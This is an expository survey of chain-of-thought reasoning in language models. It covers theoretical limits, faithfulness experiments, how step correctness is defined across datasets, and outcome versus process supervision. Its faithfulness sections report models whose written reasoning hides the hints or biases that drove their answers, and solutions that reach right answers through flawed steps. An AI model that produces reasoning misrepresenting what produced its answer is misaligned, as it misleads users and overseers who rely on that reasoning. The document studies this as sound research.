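Suppose a transformer writes t(n) tokens before answering a problem of length n. It can solve any problem that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. Every problem it can solve, a Turing machine can solve with about t(n) + log n cells of memory. If t(n) grows only like log n, the written tokens add little. If t(n) grows in proportion to n, the transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a simple machine that reads its input once and keeps track of which of a fixed number of states it is in. A transformer that answers immediately cannot do this if the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. With a polynomial number of tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

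The inclusion on the left requires a somewhat idealised transformer. Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, must give equal weight to a selected set of tokens and none to the others. Each position may attend only to earlier positions, not to itself. The network also needs a slightly more flexible version of the usual rescaling between layers. The inclusion on the right holds with or without these changes.

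*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a transformer stores numbers with a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does. If such a transformer answers immediately, it can only solve problems in AC⁰, which is a smaller class than TC⁰ because its circuits have no gates for taking a majority vote. If it writes T tokens first, and the vector representing each token grows with the logarithm of the input length, it can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can.

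All these theorems describe what a transformer could compute with suitable weights. They do not show that training finds those weights, or that trained models use the extra power in their chains of thought. There is some experimental support. Feng and colleagues trained transformers on their tasks, and the models that had to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while those trained on worked solutions learned to solve the problems and could handle longer problems than those in the training data. Li and colleagues got similar results with tasks such as combining permutations. But these experiments used small networks and large amounts of purpose-made training data.

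The impossibility results also apply only once a problem is long enough. They don't rule out a model solving Maya's pencil problem in one pass, and current models can presumably do so. In practice, though, models can fail on much shorter problems than the theory covers. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, gave 25 open models a list of swaps among four lettered boxes and asked for the final order. With written steps, the best model, Qwen3-14B, was right 99.7% of the time after 24 swaps. Without them, it was right 58% of the time after two swaps, but from four swaps on it did no better than chance, which is 1 in 24. The same was true of the other capable models. Four swaps should not be too many for a network with dozens of layers, so the models probably failed because they hadn't learned to do the task in one pass, even though their design allows it.

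### Local knowledge and the tasks that gain

Prystawski, Li and Goodman proposed in 2023 that written steps help because of how the training data is structured. Text tends to mention closely related things together and distantly related things apart, so a model learns the close connections well and the distant ones badly. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) describes the model in their theory as moving through a network of associations from the question to the answer.

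One of Brauer and colleagues' questions makes a good example. It asks which letter comes last in the name of the capital of Haryana, a state in India. Plenty of text links Haryana with Chandigarh, and any text that spells out Chandigarh shows that it ends in h. Hardly any text links Haryana with the letter h. If m stands for the intermediate result, here the name of the city, then

P(answer | question) = Σₘ P(m | question) × P(answer | m),

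provided that the answer depends on the question only through m. The model may have good estimates of both probabilities on the right and a poor one of the probability on the left. By writing down "Chandigarh", it replaces one hard guess with two easy ones. The same applies to arithmetic: 4 × 6 = 24 and 24 − 9 = 15 must both be far more common in training data than the combined calculation.

This account combines decomposition with recall, since each link is something the model remembers. It also suggests that steps should matter little when a question needs only one link. The results from Wei and colleagues' one-step problems and Lanham and colleagues' tests fit this. In Lanham's tests, a chain of thought raised accuracy from 28% to 43% on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but by less than five points on every other set of questions. On easy science questions, the model scored 96% with or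 without it. On HellaSwag, which asks for a plausible ending to a text, reasoning lowered the score from 71% to 66%. In 2024, Sprague and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred papers and also concluded that chain of thought mainly helps with mathematics and logic.

### Correct steps and faithful steps

Written steps can help on average even if a particular chain of thought did not produce the answer that follows it. Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what did produce the answer. A chain can be correct without being faithful, and vice versa.

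Suppose a model reads the pencil problem, arrives at 15 in a single pass, and then writes solution A because it was trained to show its working. Both steps are correct, but the model didn't use them to get the answer. In solution B, the model may have used the false step 24 − 9 = 14, in which case its reasoning is wrong but faithful. Solution C starts with 4 × 6 = 26 and still ends on 15, so either two errors cancelled or the model got the answer another way and wrote a subtraction to match it. Real models also recover from their mistakes without saying so. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites correct answers after wrong intermediate steps as a sign that models sometimes use computation they don't write down.

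No one can read faithfulness off the page, so researchers test it by interfering with the chain or with the question.

### Cutting the chain short and adding mistakes

Lanham and colleagues cut off chains of thought after each sentence and asked the model for its answer at that point. If the answer already matched the one from the full chain, the remaining sentences made no difference to it. In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there.

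In one example, the written steps clearly affected the model's answer. The model had to find what share of a population owns at least four televisions, given that 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The right answer is 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer.

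The table shows four of the eight question sets. The last two columns give the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over all the points at which the researchers intervened.

| Questions | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
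| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model relied on its steps for algebra but hardly at all for easy science questions. On LogiQA, the steps often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so a model can depend on its reasoning without benefiting from it. Lanham and colleagues also had a model reword the chains, and accuracy stayed about the same, which makes it unlikely that the chains carried hidden information in their exact phrasing.

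An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one, because the model may have ignored the mistake or corrected it in later steps. Some of the supposed mistakes were also not real errors. The researchers estimated that at least 80% were plausible, so up to 20% may not have been.

Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their written reasoning on most tasks. A natural explanation is that larger models can answer more of the questions without it. Xin tested models on box problems that they could not answer without written steps, and there larger models relied on the steps more. Xin replaced one arrangement in a model's written steps with a wrong one and let the model continue. The smallest Qwen3 models followed the false arrangement through to the answer 16 to 18% of the time, and the largest did so 97 to 100% of the time. Small models often lost track of the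 boxes anyway, but among models that could do the task, the trend remained when Xin counted only problems where the original steps had been right up to the replacement. Hardly any model went back to the correct order, although the full list of swaps was still in the prompt.

The models in this experiment did not use the long, self-checking reasoning of current flagship models, and the format gave them little reason to recheck earlier steps. Mathematical solutions offer more chances to catch an error. In a 2026 experiment that Xin describes, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal inserted errors into the mathematical reasoning of 13 models, and the larger models lost much less accuracy than the smaller ones. The larger models may have corrected the errors or paid less attention to the steps, and accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

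Reasoning models recheck their work, but they are not especially good at recovering from a bad start. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two of these models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They took a correct summary that the model had written at the end of an earlier solution, removed the sentences that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as the model's first step. In a second version, they changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. Then they added the word "Alternatively" and let the model continue.

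| Model | Accuracy after the correct first step | Accuracy after the altered first step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

The models wrote only slightly more after the altered step than after the correct one, so they evidently did little extra checking. An ordinary early mistake would have a smaller effect than the one measured here, because the "first step" was nearly a complete solution, which made the correct version unusually helpful and the altered version unusually misleading. In a separate test of eight models, flawed first steps lowered accuracy by at most 11.4%.

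Liao and colleagues also report that models are about 40% less accurate when their own first step points to a wrong answer. This is only a correlation, and hard problems lead to both bad first steps and bad final answers. The gap persisted when the researchers grouped problems by difficulty, but each group still covered a wide range of difficulty.

Much of the text in the same experiments may have been unnecessary for reaching the answer. The DeepSeek model wrote about as much when the first step was already enough to reach the right answer as when it was not. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) mentions similar findings by Boppana and colleagues, who call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

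### Hidden hints

Another kind of test adds a hint to the question instead of altering the chain. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The model first answers a multiple-choice question without the hint. The researchers then add a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is an option the model did not choose. If the model switches to B and its reasoning never mentions the professor, the test counts the reasoning as unfaithful.

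In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used a subtler hint, reordering the options in the example questions so that the right answer was always A. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, this kind of reordering lowered accuracy by up to 36%, and the models never mentioned it, instead giving plausible reasons for whichever option they had picked. Brauer and colleagues report that when Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models in 2025, the rate at which the models mentioned the hints they used was often below 20%, though it was much higher in some settings. Reasoning models may still be more faithful than ordinary models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three of them, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more so, but it covered only one type of hint on one set of questions.

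Zaman and Srivastava object that a chain that omits the hint may be incomplete but otherwise accurate, because a short text can't list everything that influenced an answer. They repeated the test on three small models, and at least 80% of the switched answers came with no mention of the hint. They then replaced those chains with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the reasoning had affected those answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

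They also asked whether the model would mention the hint if it had more attempts. If n sampled chains switch to the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen chains mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, one of the models reached almost 90% at k = 16. The other two stayed below 50%, and hints in the form of metadata or black squares hardly benefited from more attempts.

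The argument that omission is not deception seems right, but this measure supports it only weakly. Suppose 13 of 128 chains mention the hint. At k = 16, the formula already gives more than 80%. But a user normally sees only one chain, which would omit the hint that changed the answer about nine times out of ten.

These tests mostly use general knowledge questions, where a model can easily argue for any of the options. A convincing derivation of a wrong number is harder to write, so the results may not carry over to mathematics at the same rates. The closest mathematical equivalent is a problem whose answer the model has seen in its training data or in the prompt. The model can then write steps that lead to that answer, as STaR prompts it to do.

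A step-level verifier would not detect whether a model used its written steps or added them afterwards, because it checks only the problem and the steps, and should accept them if every step is valid. This doesn't affect the validity of a proof, but it matters when someone wants to know why a model made a mistake, or expects good reasoning on one problem to mean good reasoning on the next. In those cases, researchers need to examine the model's computation itself. Brauer and colleagues recovered hidden intermediate values from models' internal states with 82 to 94% accuracy, but only on short problems with a known structure and on models whose internals they could access.

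## What a step is and when it counts as correct

To judge a solution step by step, researchers have to decide where each step begins and ends, and what makes a step correct. They have made both decisions differently, so the same line of reasoning can be labeled correct in one dataset and incorrect in another.

### Dividing a solution into steps

The simplest rule is that every line is a step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used this rule for solutions to GSM8K problems. It can cause trivial errors. One of the study's annotators rejected a correct solution because the blank line before its final answer counted as a step.

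In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned their generator to write one step per line, which made its solutions easy to divide. They then paid people to label the steps of its solutions to MATH problems, producing PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels.

Line breaks don't reliably mark steps when the solutions come from many different models. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had this problem when they built *ProcessBench*, a set of 3,400 solutions for testing whether a model can find the first error. Models often put a double line break between steps, but some solutions had so many breaks that the steps were short and logically incomplete, while others had long paragraphs that combined several inferences. The researchers replaced all the line breaks with spaces and had a model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, divide the text again. The model altered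 the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the researchers removed any solution whose final answer had changed.

A step that is too short may not contain a claim for an annotator to judge, as when a break falls after "Maya has 4 boxes of 6 pencils, so there are". *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) warns that verifiers may penalise valid reasoning just because a break is in an awkward place. Shorter steps also mean more labels to pay for.

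If a step is too long, its label doesn't show where the error is. If all of solution B is one step, that step is wrong, and the label no longer shows that the multiplication was right. The share of correct steps drops from one half to zero, although the text is the same. A process reward model (PRM) is a verifier trained to score every step, and an outcome reward model (ORM) is one trained on whether the final answer is right. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) points out that an ORM is a PRM that treats the whole solution as one step.

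The long reasoning of recent models is harder to divide into steps because it contains false starts, checks and changes of plan. *ATTNPO* (2026) starts a new step at phrases such as "Wait", and at "First" or "Therefore" if they follow a double line break, and then merges very short fragments. *StepWiser* (2025) has a model divide the text by purpose, so that setting up an equation is one step and checking the answer is another. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) cuts the text into pieces of roughly equal length. That may be good enough for its aim of shortening reasoning, but a cut in the middle of an equation would make correctness hard to judge. *TRACES* (2026) reviews the methods in use and finds no consensus on what a step is.

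### Five definitions of a correct step

Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first "major mistake" in a solution, meaning a step that gives incorrect information or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Steps before the major mistake count as correct, and the mistake and all later steps count as incorrect. Each label therefore describes the solution up to and including that step, not the step on its own.

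Lightman and colleagues labelled each step positive, neutral or negative. According to their instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative, so a correct calculation could be negative if it is too hard to check. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe neutral as a label for ambiguous steps, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid. The neutral label let them decide later whether to count those steps as correct or incorrect.

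For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues gave annotators four kinds of error to look for:

- mathematical errors, such as a wrong calculation or a misapplied formula
- logical errors, such as an invalid deduction or an unwarranted assumption
- conceptual errors, where the model misunderstands a mathematical idea or the problem
- completeness errors, where a condition or justification is missing and the gap affects the validity of the solution.

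The annotators could also mark errors of other kinds, and they did not have to record which kind they had found.

*HARD2VERIFY* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the strictest rule, under which a step is incorrect if it rests in any way on an earlier error. If a model writes 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8, both steps are wrong. The paper's dataset, Hard2Verify, labels every step of 200 solutions to recent competition problems. When a step used a theorem, annotators had to check that the theorem's conditions held. When a model wrote that a second case followed "by a similar argument", they had to check that it did. When a model forgot a case, there was no step to label, so they marked the conclusion that depended on the missing case as incorrect.

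Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues relied mostly on Lean to decide which steps are correct. In LeanPRM, the model that wrote each proof also wrote a Lean version of every step. The first step that failed for mathematical reasons counts as incorrect, as do all later steps. In one of their examples, step 5 of a six-step proof is an unjustified claim that conjugation by y fixes x, so steps 1 to 4 count as correct and steps 5 and 6 as incorrect. Unjustified assumptions were the most common type of first error in their data.

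### Hard cases

All five definitions reject the first step of solutions C and D, 4 × 6 = 26. They differ on what comes after an error and on steps that are true but flawed in some other way. The table applies them to five cases:

- **After an error.** The second step of C, 26 − 9 = 15, or of D, 26 − 9 = 17.
- **Useless.** Solution A has an extra step, "24 is an even number".
- **Dead end.** A model wants to prove that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² is always less than 2. It begins by noting that this sum is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. That is true, but the second sum grows without limit, so the comparison cannot lead to a proof.
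- **Unjustified.** A step states a true result that needs an argument and gives none.
- **Correction.** After writing 4 × 6 = 26, the model continues, "Wait, 4 × 6 = 24".

| Step | Uesato and colleagues | PRM800K | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | LeanPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After an error (C and D) | incorrect | no label | no label | incorrect | incorrect |
| Useless | correct | neutral | correct | correct | correct |
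| Dead end | incorrect | neutral or negative | correct | correct | correct |
| Unjustified | correct | negative if hard to check | incorrect if the gap affects validity | incorrect | incorrect if the Lean step fails |
| Correction | incorrect | no label | no label | probably correct | incorrect |

None of these definitions separates the false subtraction in C from the valid one in D. Some datasets do, such as PRMBench, a 2025 test set that counts only the erroneous steps themselves as incorrect. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues instructed models to reject every step after the first error, so they decided not to use PRMBench's standard score, which would have penalised models for following that instruction.

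Only the definition from Uesato and colleagues clearly makes the dead end incorrect. To apply it, an annotator has to know how the solution could continue. Most of the other rules depend only on what the model has written so far.

The correction "Wait, 4 × 6 = 24" comes after an error but does not depend on it, so it should pass under the Hard2Verify rule. In LeanPRM it would fail simply because it comes after the error. The solution as a whole would still fail under Hard2Verify, which requires every step to be correct.

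These differences can affect a verifier's benchmark scores. A verifier trained on LeanPRM did worse on ProcessBench than one trained on PRM800K, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues mention the datasets' different treatment of missing justifications as a possible reason. They also note that the problems in ProcessBench resemble those in PRM800K, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the definition of a correct step.

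### Why many datasets stop at the first error

Labels after the first error are hard to define, as the second step of D shows. Zheng and colleagues stopped at the first error to avoid this problem, and their annotators only had to give one number per solution.

Lightman and colleagues had two other reasons for stopping at the first mistake. It simplified the comparison between training on step labels and training on labels for whole solutions. Both kinds of label give the same information about a correct solution, and for an incorrect one, step labels add only the location of the first mistake. Stopping there also kept the amount of labeling work similar for both, because a person without an answer to check against has to find a mistake anyway to know that a solution is wrong.

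This convention suits short solutions, where a model that makes a mistake rarely recovers. Reasoning models often do recover, and *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that their reasoning needs different labels. Under its rules, a step that builds on an error is incorrect, but a step that corrects the error or starts a new, sound approach is correct. The second step of D is still incorrect, while "Wait, 4 × 6 = 24" and everything that properly follows from it are correct.

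To show that the old convention causes problems, Yang and colleagues gave three existing PRMs two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one without errors and one with errors that the model later corrected. The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the self-corrected ones. Skywork-PRM-7B accepted 93% and 59%, and MathShepherd-PRM-7B accepted 79% and 27%.

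The experiment counts each rejection of a self-corrected solution as a mistake by the PRM. But such a solution contains an incorrect step, so rejecting it would be correct by ProcessBench's standard. The results therefore show that these PRMs are poorly suited to choosing among long solutions by their answers, but not that they misjudge individual steps.

### Relevance, coherence and redundancy

Being correct is not the only thing people want from a step. Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, score validity and redundancy separately. They trained models on PRM800K to estimate the probability that a step is positive, neutral or negative, and then calculated

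validity = p(positive) + p(neutral), and redundancy = p(neutral).

If a model gives "24 is an even number" probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the step has a validity of 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 and a redundancy of 0.7. A solution takes the validity of its least valid step and the redundancy of its most redundant step.

Xia and colleagues found that redundant steps were much harder for models to identify than invalid ones. They measured this with the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen faulty step as worse than a randomly chosen sound one. The best AUC was 92.8% for invalid steps and 72.2% for redundant steps, where guessing would give 50%. They attributed the gap to the ambiguity of redundancy. A step that one reader finds unnecessary may help another follow the argument.

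*What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang et al., 2025) uses two other criteria. A step is relevant if it addresses a necessary part of the problem, and coherent if it follows logically from the steps before it. The second step of D, 26 − 9 = 17, is both, although it would count as incorrect in Hard2Verify. In C, 26 − 9 = 15 is relevant but not coherent, so these criteria distinguish the two solutions.

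Do and colleagues had mathematics education experts label 100 GSM8K solutions, half of which contained an error. Among the flawed solutions, those in which every step was relevant and coherent reached the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 24% for the rest. Do and colleagues take this as evidence that relevance and coherence help a model succeed. But this is a correlation in about 50 solutions, and the relevant and coherent ones may have done better because their errors were smaller.

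They also recommend showing a judge only the problem and the earlier steps, so that it cannot use hindsight. On the GSM8K solutions, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's agreement with people about correctness to 89.7%, from 63.2% when it saw the whole solution. Agreement about relevance stayed at 80.5%, and agreement about coherence hardly changed.

### How far experts agree

ProcessBench provides the best evidence on how often experts agree about errors. Zheng and colleagues hired people with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, who first had to pass an exam. Many still hesitated when they did not know how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three experts labelled each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added up to two more, one at a time, stopping when three had chosen the same first error or agreed that there was none. The researchers discarded about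 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed.

The table shows how often the first three experts agreed on the solutions that remained.

| Problems | Erroneous solutions | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Agreement across all the solutions must have been lower, because these figures exclude the solutions that the researchers discarded. Some of the gap between the columns is expected, because experts who judge a solution wrong must also pick the same step out of several to count as agreeing. Some of those who disagreed may have seen the same error but placed its start at different steps.

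Uesato and colleagues found higher agreement on grade-school problems, with two annotators choosing the same first error 92% of the time in their training data. This figure is slightly too high because they had removed annotators who often disagreed with others on the same solutions.

Agreement was much weaker on whether a solution with the right answer contained any error at all. The raw figure was still 87%, but most of these solutions were fine, so two people who approved nearly everything would also have agreed most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

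κ = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where p is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.915 for the first error in the training data but only 0.34 for solutions with right answers, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer usually comes from a clear mistake, while errors behind right answers are more subtle.

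Longer reviews may help. For Hard2Verify, 52 annotators did one round of labelling and three rounds of review. On average, a solution took 90 minutes to label and 63 minutes to review, and the annotators could use reference solutions, software and language models. Pandit and colleagues do not report how often the annotators agreed, so it is unclear how much difference the extra work made.

### Flawed steps behind right answers

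ProcessBench also shows how often solutions with right answers contain errors. The experts found errors in 3.5% of the 200 right-answer solutions to GSM8K problems. For the other sets, with 500 right-answer solutions each, the figures were 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH.

These solutions came from twelve open Qwen and LLaMA models, all from 2024, with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights. Zheng and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p of 0.9, so the model chose each token from the smallest set of likely tokens that together had a probability of at least 90%. They left the weaker models out of the two hardest sets and avoided taking too many solutions from the strongest or weakest models. The rates are therefore for a mixture of models. No model was much worse than the others, and every model's rate was higher on harder problems.

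The 51.8% for Omni-MATH needs some care because the experts did not record the kinds of error, so some of the flawed solutions may have had gaps in the argument but no false statements. Some of the problems are also open-ended, with no short answer to check, so a "right answer" to them is weaker evidence of sound reasoning. Pandit and colleagues classify 10.3% of ProcessBench as open-ended, all of it from Omni-MATH, or about 350 of that set's 1,000 solutions. However, the experts disagreed most about erroneous solutions, so discarding the disputed ones probably made the rates too low.

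The measured error rate also depends on how many annotators must find a major mistake for a solution to count as flawed. Uesato and colleagues had two people check 200 GSM8K solutions with correct final answers from each of ten systems built on a 70-billion-parameter model. Between 3.4% and 19.8% of the solutions contained a major mistake, depending on how the system was trained and how it chose its answer. The 19.8% is an average over annotators; for the same system, the rate was 7.9% if both had to find a mistake and 31.7% if only one did.

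The problem persists in newer models on hard proofs. The solutions in Hard2Verify came from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all released in 2025, and annotators accepted 58% of the 1,860 steps. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. The strict rule also marks every step that depends on an earlier mistake as incorrect, which lowers the share of correct steps but does not change the number of error-free solutions.

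## Feedback on answers and feedback on steps

Experts can spend an hour or more labelling the steps of one hard solution, while a program can check its final answer instantly. Whether step labels are worth the experts' time depends on what models learn from each kind of feedback.

Outcome supervision gives training feedback only on whether the final answer is right, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. Both can be used to train generators as well as verifiers, but most of the research compares verifiers trained with outcome supervision (ORMs) to verifiers trained with process supervision (PRMs). The table shows the training targets each would get for the four solutions to the pencil problem, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.

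| Solution | Steps | ORM targets | PRM targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 6 = 24, 24 − 9 = 15 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| B | 4 × 6 = 24, 24 − 9 = 14 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| C | 4 × 6 = 26, 26 − 9 = 15 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| D | 4 × 6 = 26, 26 − 9 = 17 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The PRM targets follow Uesato and colleagues' rule that a step is correct only if everything up to that point is correct. Lightman and colleagues stopped labeling at the first error, so their PRM would get only one 0 each for C and D.

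If yₜ is the target after step t and pₜ is the probability of "correct" that the verifier gives there, training usually minimises

−Σₜ [yₜ log pₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − pₜ)].

Suppose a verifier gives the first step of B a probability of 0.9. Its loss on that step is 0.11 if it is trained as a PRM. If it is trained as an ORM, the loss is 2.30 because the solution later goes wrong.

This information isn't available to the ORM when it scores the first step, since it reads from left to right. Its average loss is lowest if it predicts how often solutions with this beginning reach the right answer. If 80 out of 100 solutions that start with 4 × 6 = 24 end in 15, the best prediction is 0.8. If only 2 out of 100 solutions that start with 4 × 6 = 26 end in 15, the best prediction is 0.02. An ORM can therefore learn to give a false step a low score even if nobody has labelled that step.

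### The first verifier for GSM8K

To train their verifier, Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on the training problems for only two passes, because further training made its solutions too similar. The generator then produced 100 solutions to each problem, about 750,000 in all, and a program labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer. The verifier trained on these for one pass, learning to estimate after every token the probability that the solution was correct. It was also trained to predict the next token in written solutions, which improved its judgments. At test time the generator produced 100 solutions to each new problem, and the verifier picked the one with the highest score.

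With a verifier, a model with 6 billion weights did slightly better than a fine-tuned model about 30 times larger, with 175 billion. The verifier helped only when there were enough training problems. On small training sets, it probably memorised the right answers before it learned to recognise good reasoning.

Even the successful verifiers may not have checked solutions very thoroughly. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which led Cobbe and colleagues to suspect that the verifiers were relying on coarse rules of thumb. Results for the 6-billion-parameter model also got worse when the verifier chose among more than 400 solutions. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution, but also a wrong one that the verifier scores too highly.

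Early signs also suggested that a verifier trained on answer labels can respond to errors in the steps. In one published example, the verifier gave a low score to a solution with the right answer but faulty reasoning, even though such a solution would have been labelled correct in its training data.

### The argument for labelling steps

The case for process supervision rests on five premises:

1. A solution can reach the right answer through wrong steps.
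2. Feedback on answers alone rewards such solutions.
3. Step labels show where a solution went wrong.
4. People can provide reliable step labels at a bearable cost.
5. A verifier trained on these labels also works on new solutions and new problems.

If all five hold, step labels should produce verifiers that choose better solutions, and generators trained with those verifiers should reason better.

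Right answers can rest on wrong steps. In ProcessBench, experts found errors in 3.5% to 51.8% of solutions with right answers, depending on the problems. When training rewards only the final answer, these solutions earn the same reward as fully correct ones. Uesato and colleagues give an example from a model trained this way. The model had to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses every 2 days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly found 6 masks a day, then wrote "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by 2 to get 12, the right answer. Such cases are rare on grade-school problems, though, so training on answers mostly favours sound reasoning there.

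Step labels are most informative on hard problems. If 95% of a generator's solutions to a problem are wrong, learning that one more is wrong provides only 0.07 bits of information. Learning which of ten equally likely steps contains the first error provides another 3.3 bits. Lightman and colleagues call the task of working out which step went wrong "credit assignment", and they believe process supervision works mainly because it makes this task easier.

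The weakest premise is that labels are reliable and affordable. Annotators often disagree about subtle errors, and good annotators are hard to find. Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidates on four solutions each and accepted the 21 who got at least three right. They later discarded the work of four of those 21, which made up about a fifth of the training labels. Lightman and colleagues accepted people who agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions, and kept checking their work afterwards.

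The time needed to label a solution's steps depends on the problem. Lightman and colleagues collected labels for 75,000 solutions. At the 90 minutes per solution that Hard2Verify's annotators needed, labeling them would have taken more than 50 working years. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to label steps automatically. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the remaining trade-off: rewards for answers are easy to collect but sparse, while rewards for steps are more frequent but harder to collect and easier to exploit if badly specified.

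The premise that such verifiers generalise needs experiments, and the two main studies reached different results.

### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in several ways and measured two error rates. The final-answer error is the share of test problems the model got wrong. The trace error is the share of solutions with correct final answers in which annotators found a major mistake.

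Some of their generators were trained on the human-written solutions in GSM8K, which is a form of process supervision because the model learns to imitate every step. Others were given only five written solutions, as examples in a prompt, and then trained with reinforcement learning. The simplest version made 96 attempts at each problem, kept the solutions with the right answer, much as STaR does, and ran for up to five rounds. In other versions, an ORM picked the best whole solution, or a PRM picked the best of 96 candidates for each step.

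At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions. When there was no verifier, the researchers chose the most common answer. When there was one, they added up its scores for each answer and chose the answer with the highest total.

| Written solutions in training | Reinforcement learning guided by | Answer chosen by | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | final answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
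| yes | none | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| no | final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| yes | none | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| yes | none | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| yes | final answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| no | ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| yes | ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| yes | PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The kind of supervision made little difference to the final-answer error rate. Without a verifier, the model trained on answers had an error rate of 23.5%, compared with 22.3% for the model trained on written solutions. Training on answers required one to four tokens of human-provided text per problem, while training on written solutions required hundreds.

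The difference in reasoning was much larger. Uesato and colleagues report that the lowest trace error from reinforcement learning directly on final answers was 12.4%, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. But rewarding final answers did not lead to poor reasoning in a model that had first trained on written solutions. Its trace error was only 3.7% when an ORM chose its solutions.

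The model with a trace error of 5.5% had no step labels and no written solutions beyond the five in its prompt. It learned from an ORM that had learned only from answers. The experiments therefore do not show that low trace error requires step labels. Uesato and colleagues conclude that it requires either process-based feedback or a verifier that imitates such feedback.

The trace error rates are also uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. Counting only traces in which both annotators found a mistake would lower the 12.4% to 2.1% and the 3.8% to 0.5%, while counting those in which at least one did would raise them to 22.8% and 7.1%.

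Verifiers also helped decide when not to answer. When the model trained on written solutions could skip the 30% of problems where its PRM was least confident, its final-answer error on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

### Why an ORM can learn to judge steps

Most surprisingly, the ORM's predictions agreed with the step labels more often than with the outcome labels it had trained on. On 162 solutions with 913 labelled steps, the agreement rates were 85% and 77% respectively.

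This is partly expected. The first step of B has an outcome label of 0 and a step label of 1. An ORM that predicts the chance of success should give this step a high score, matching the step label, because the error has not happened yet. But Uesato and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at last steps, where the two labels differ only if a solution reaches the right answer through a mistake, as C does. So the ORM must have rejected some solutions like C, even though such solutions were labelled correct in its training data.

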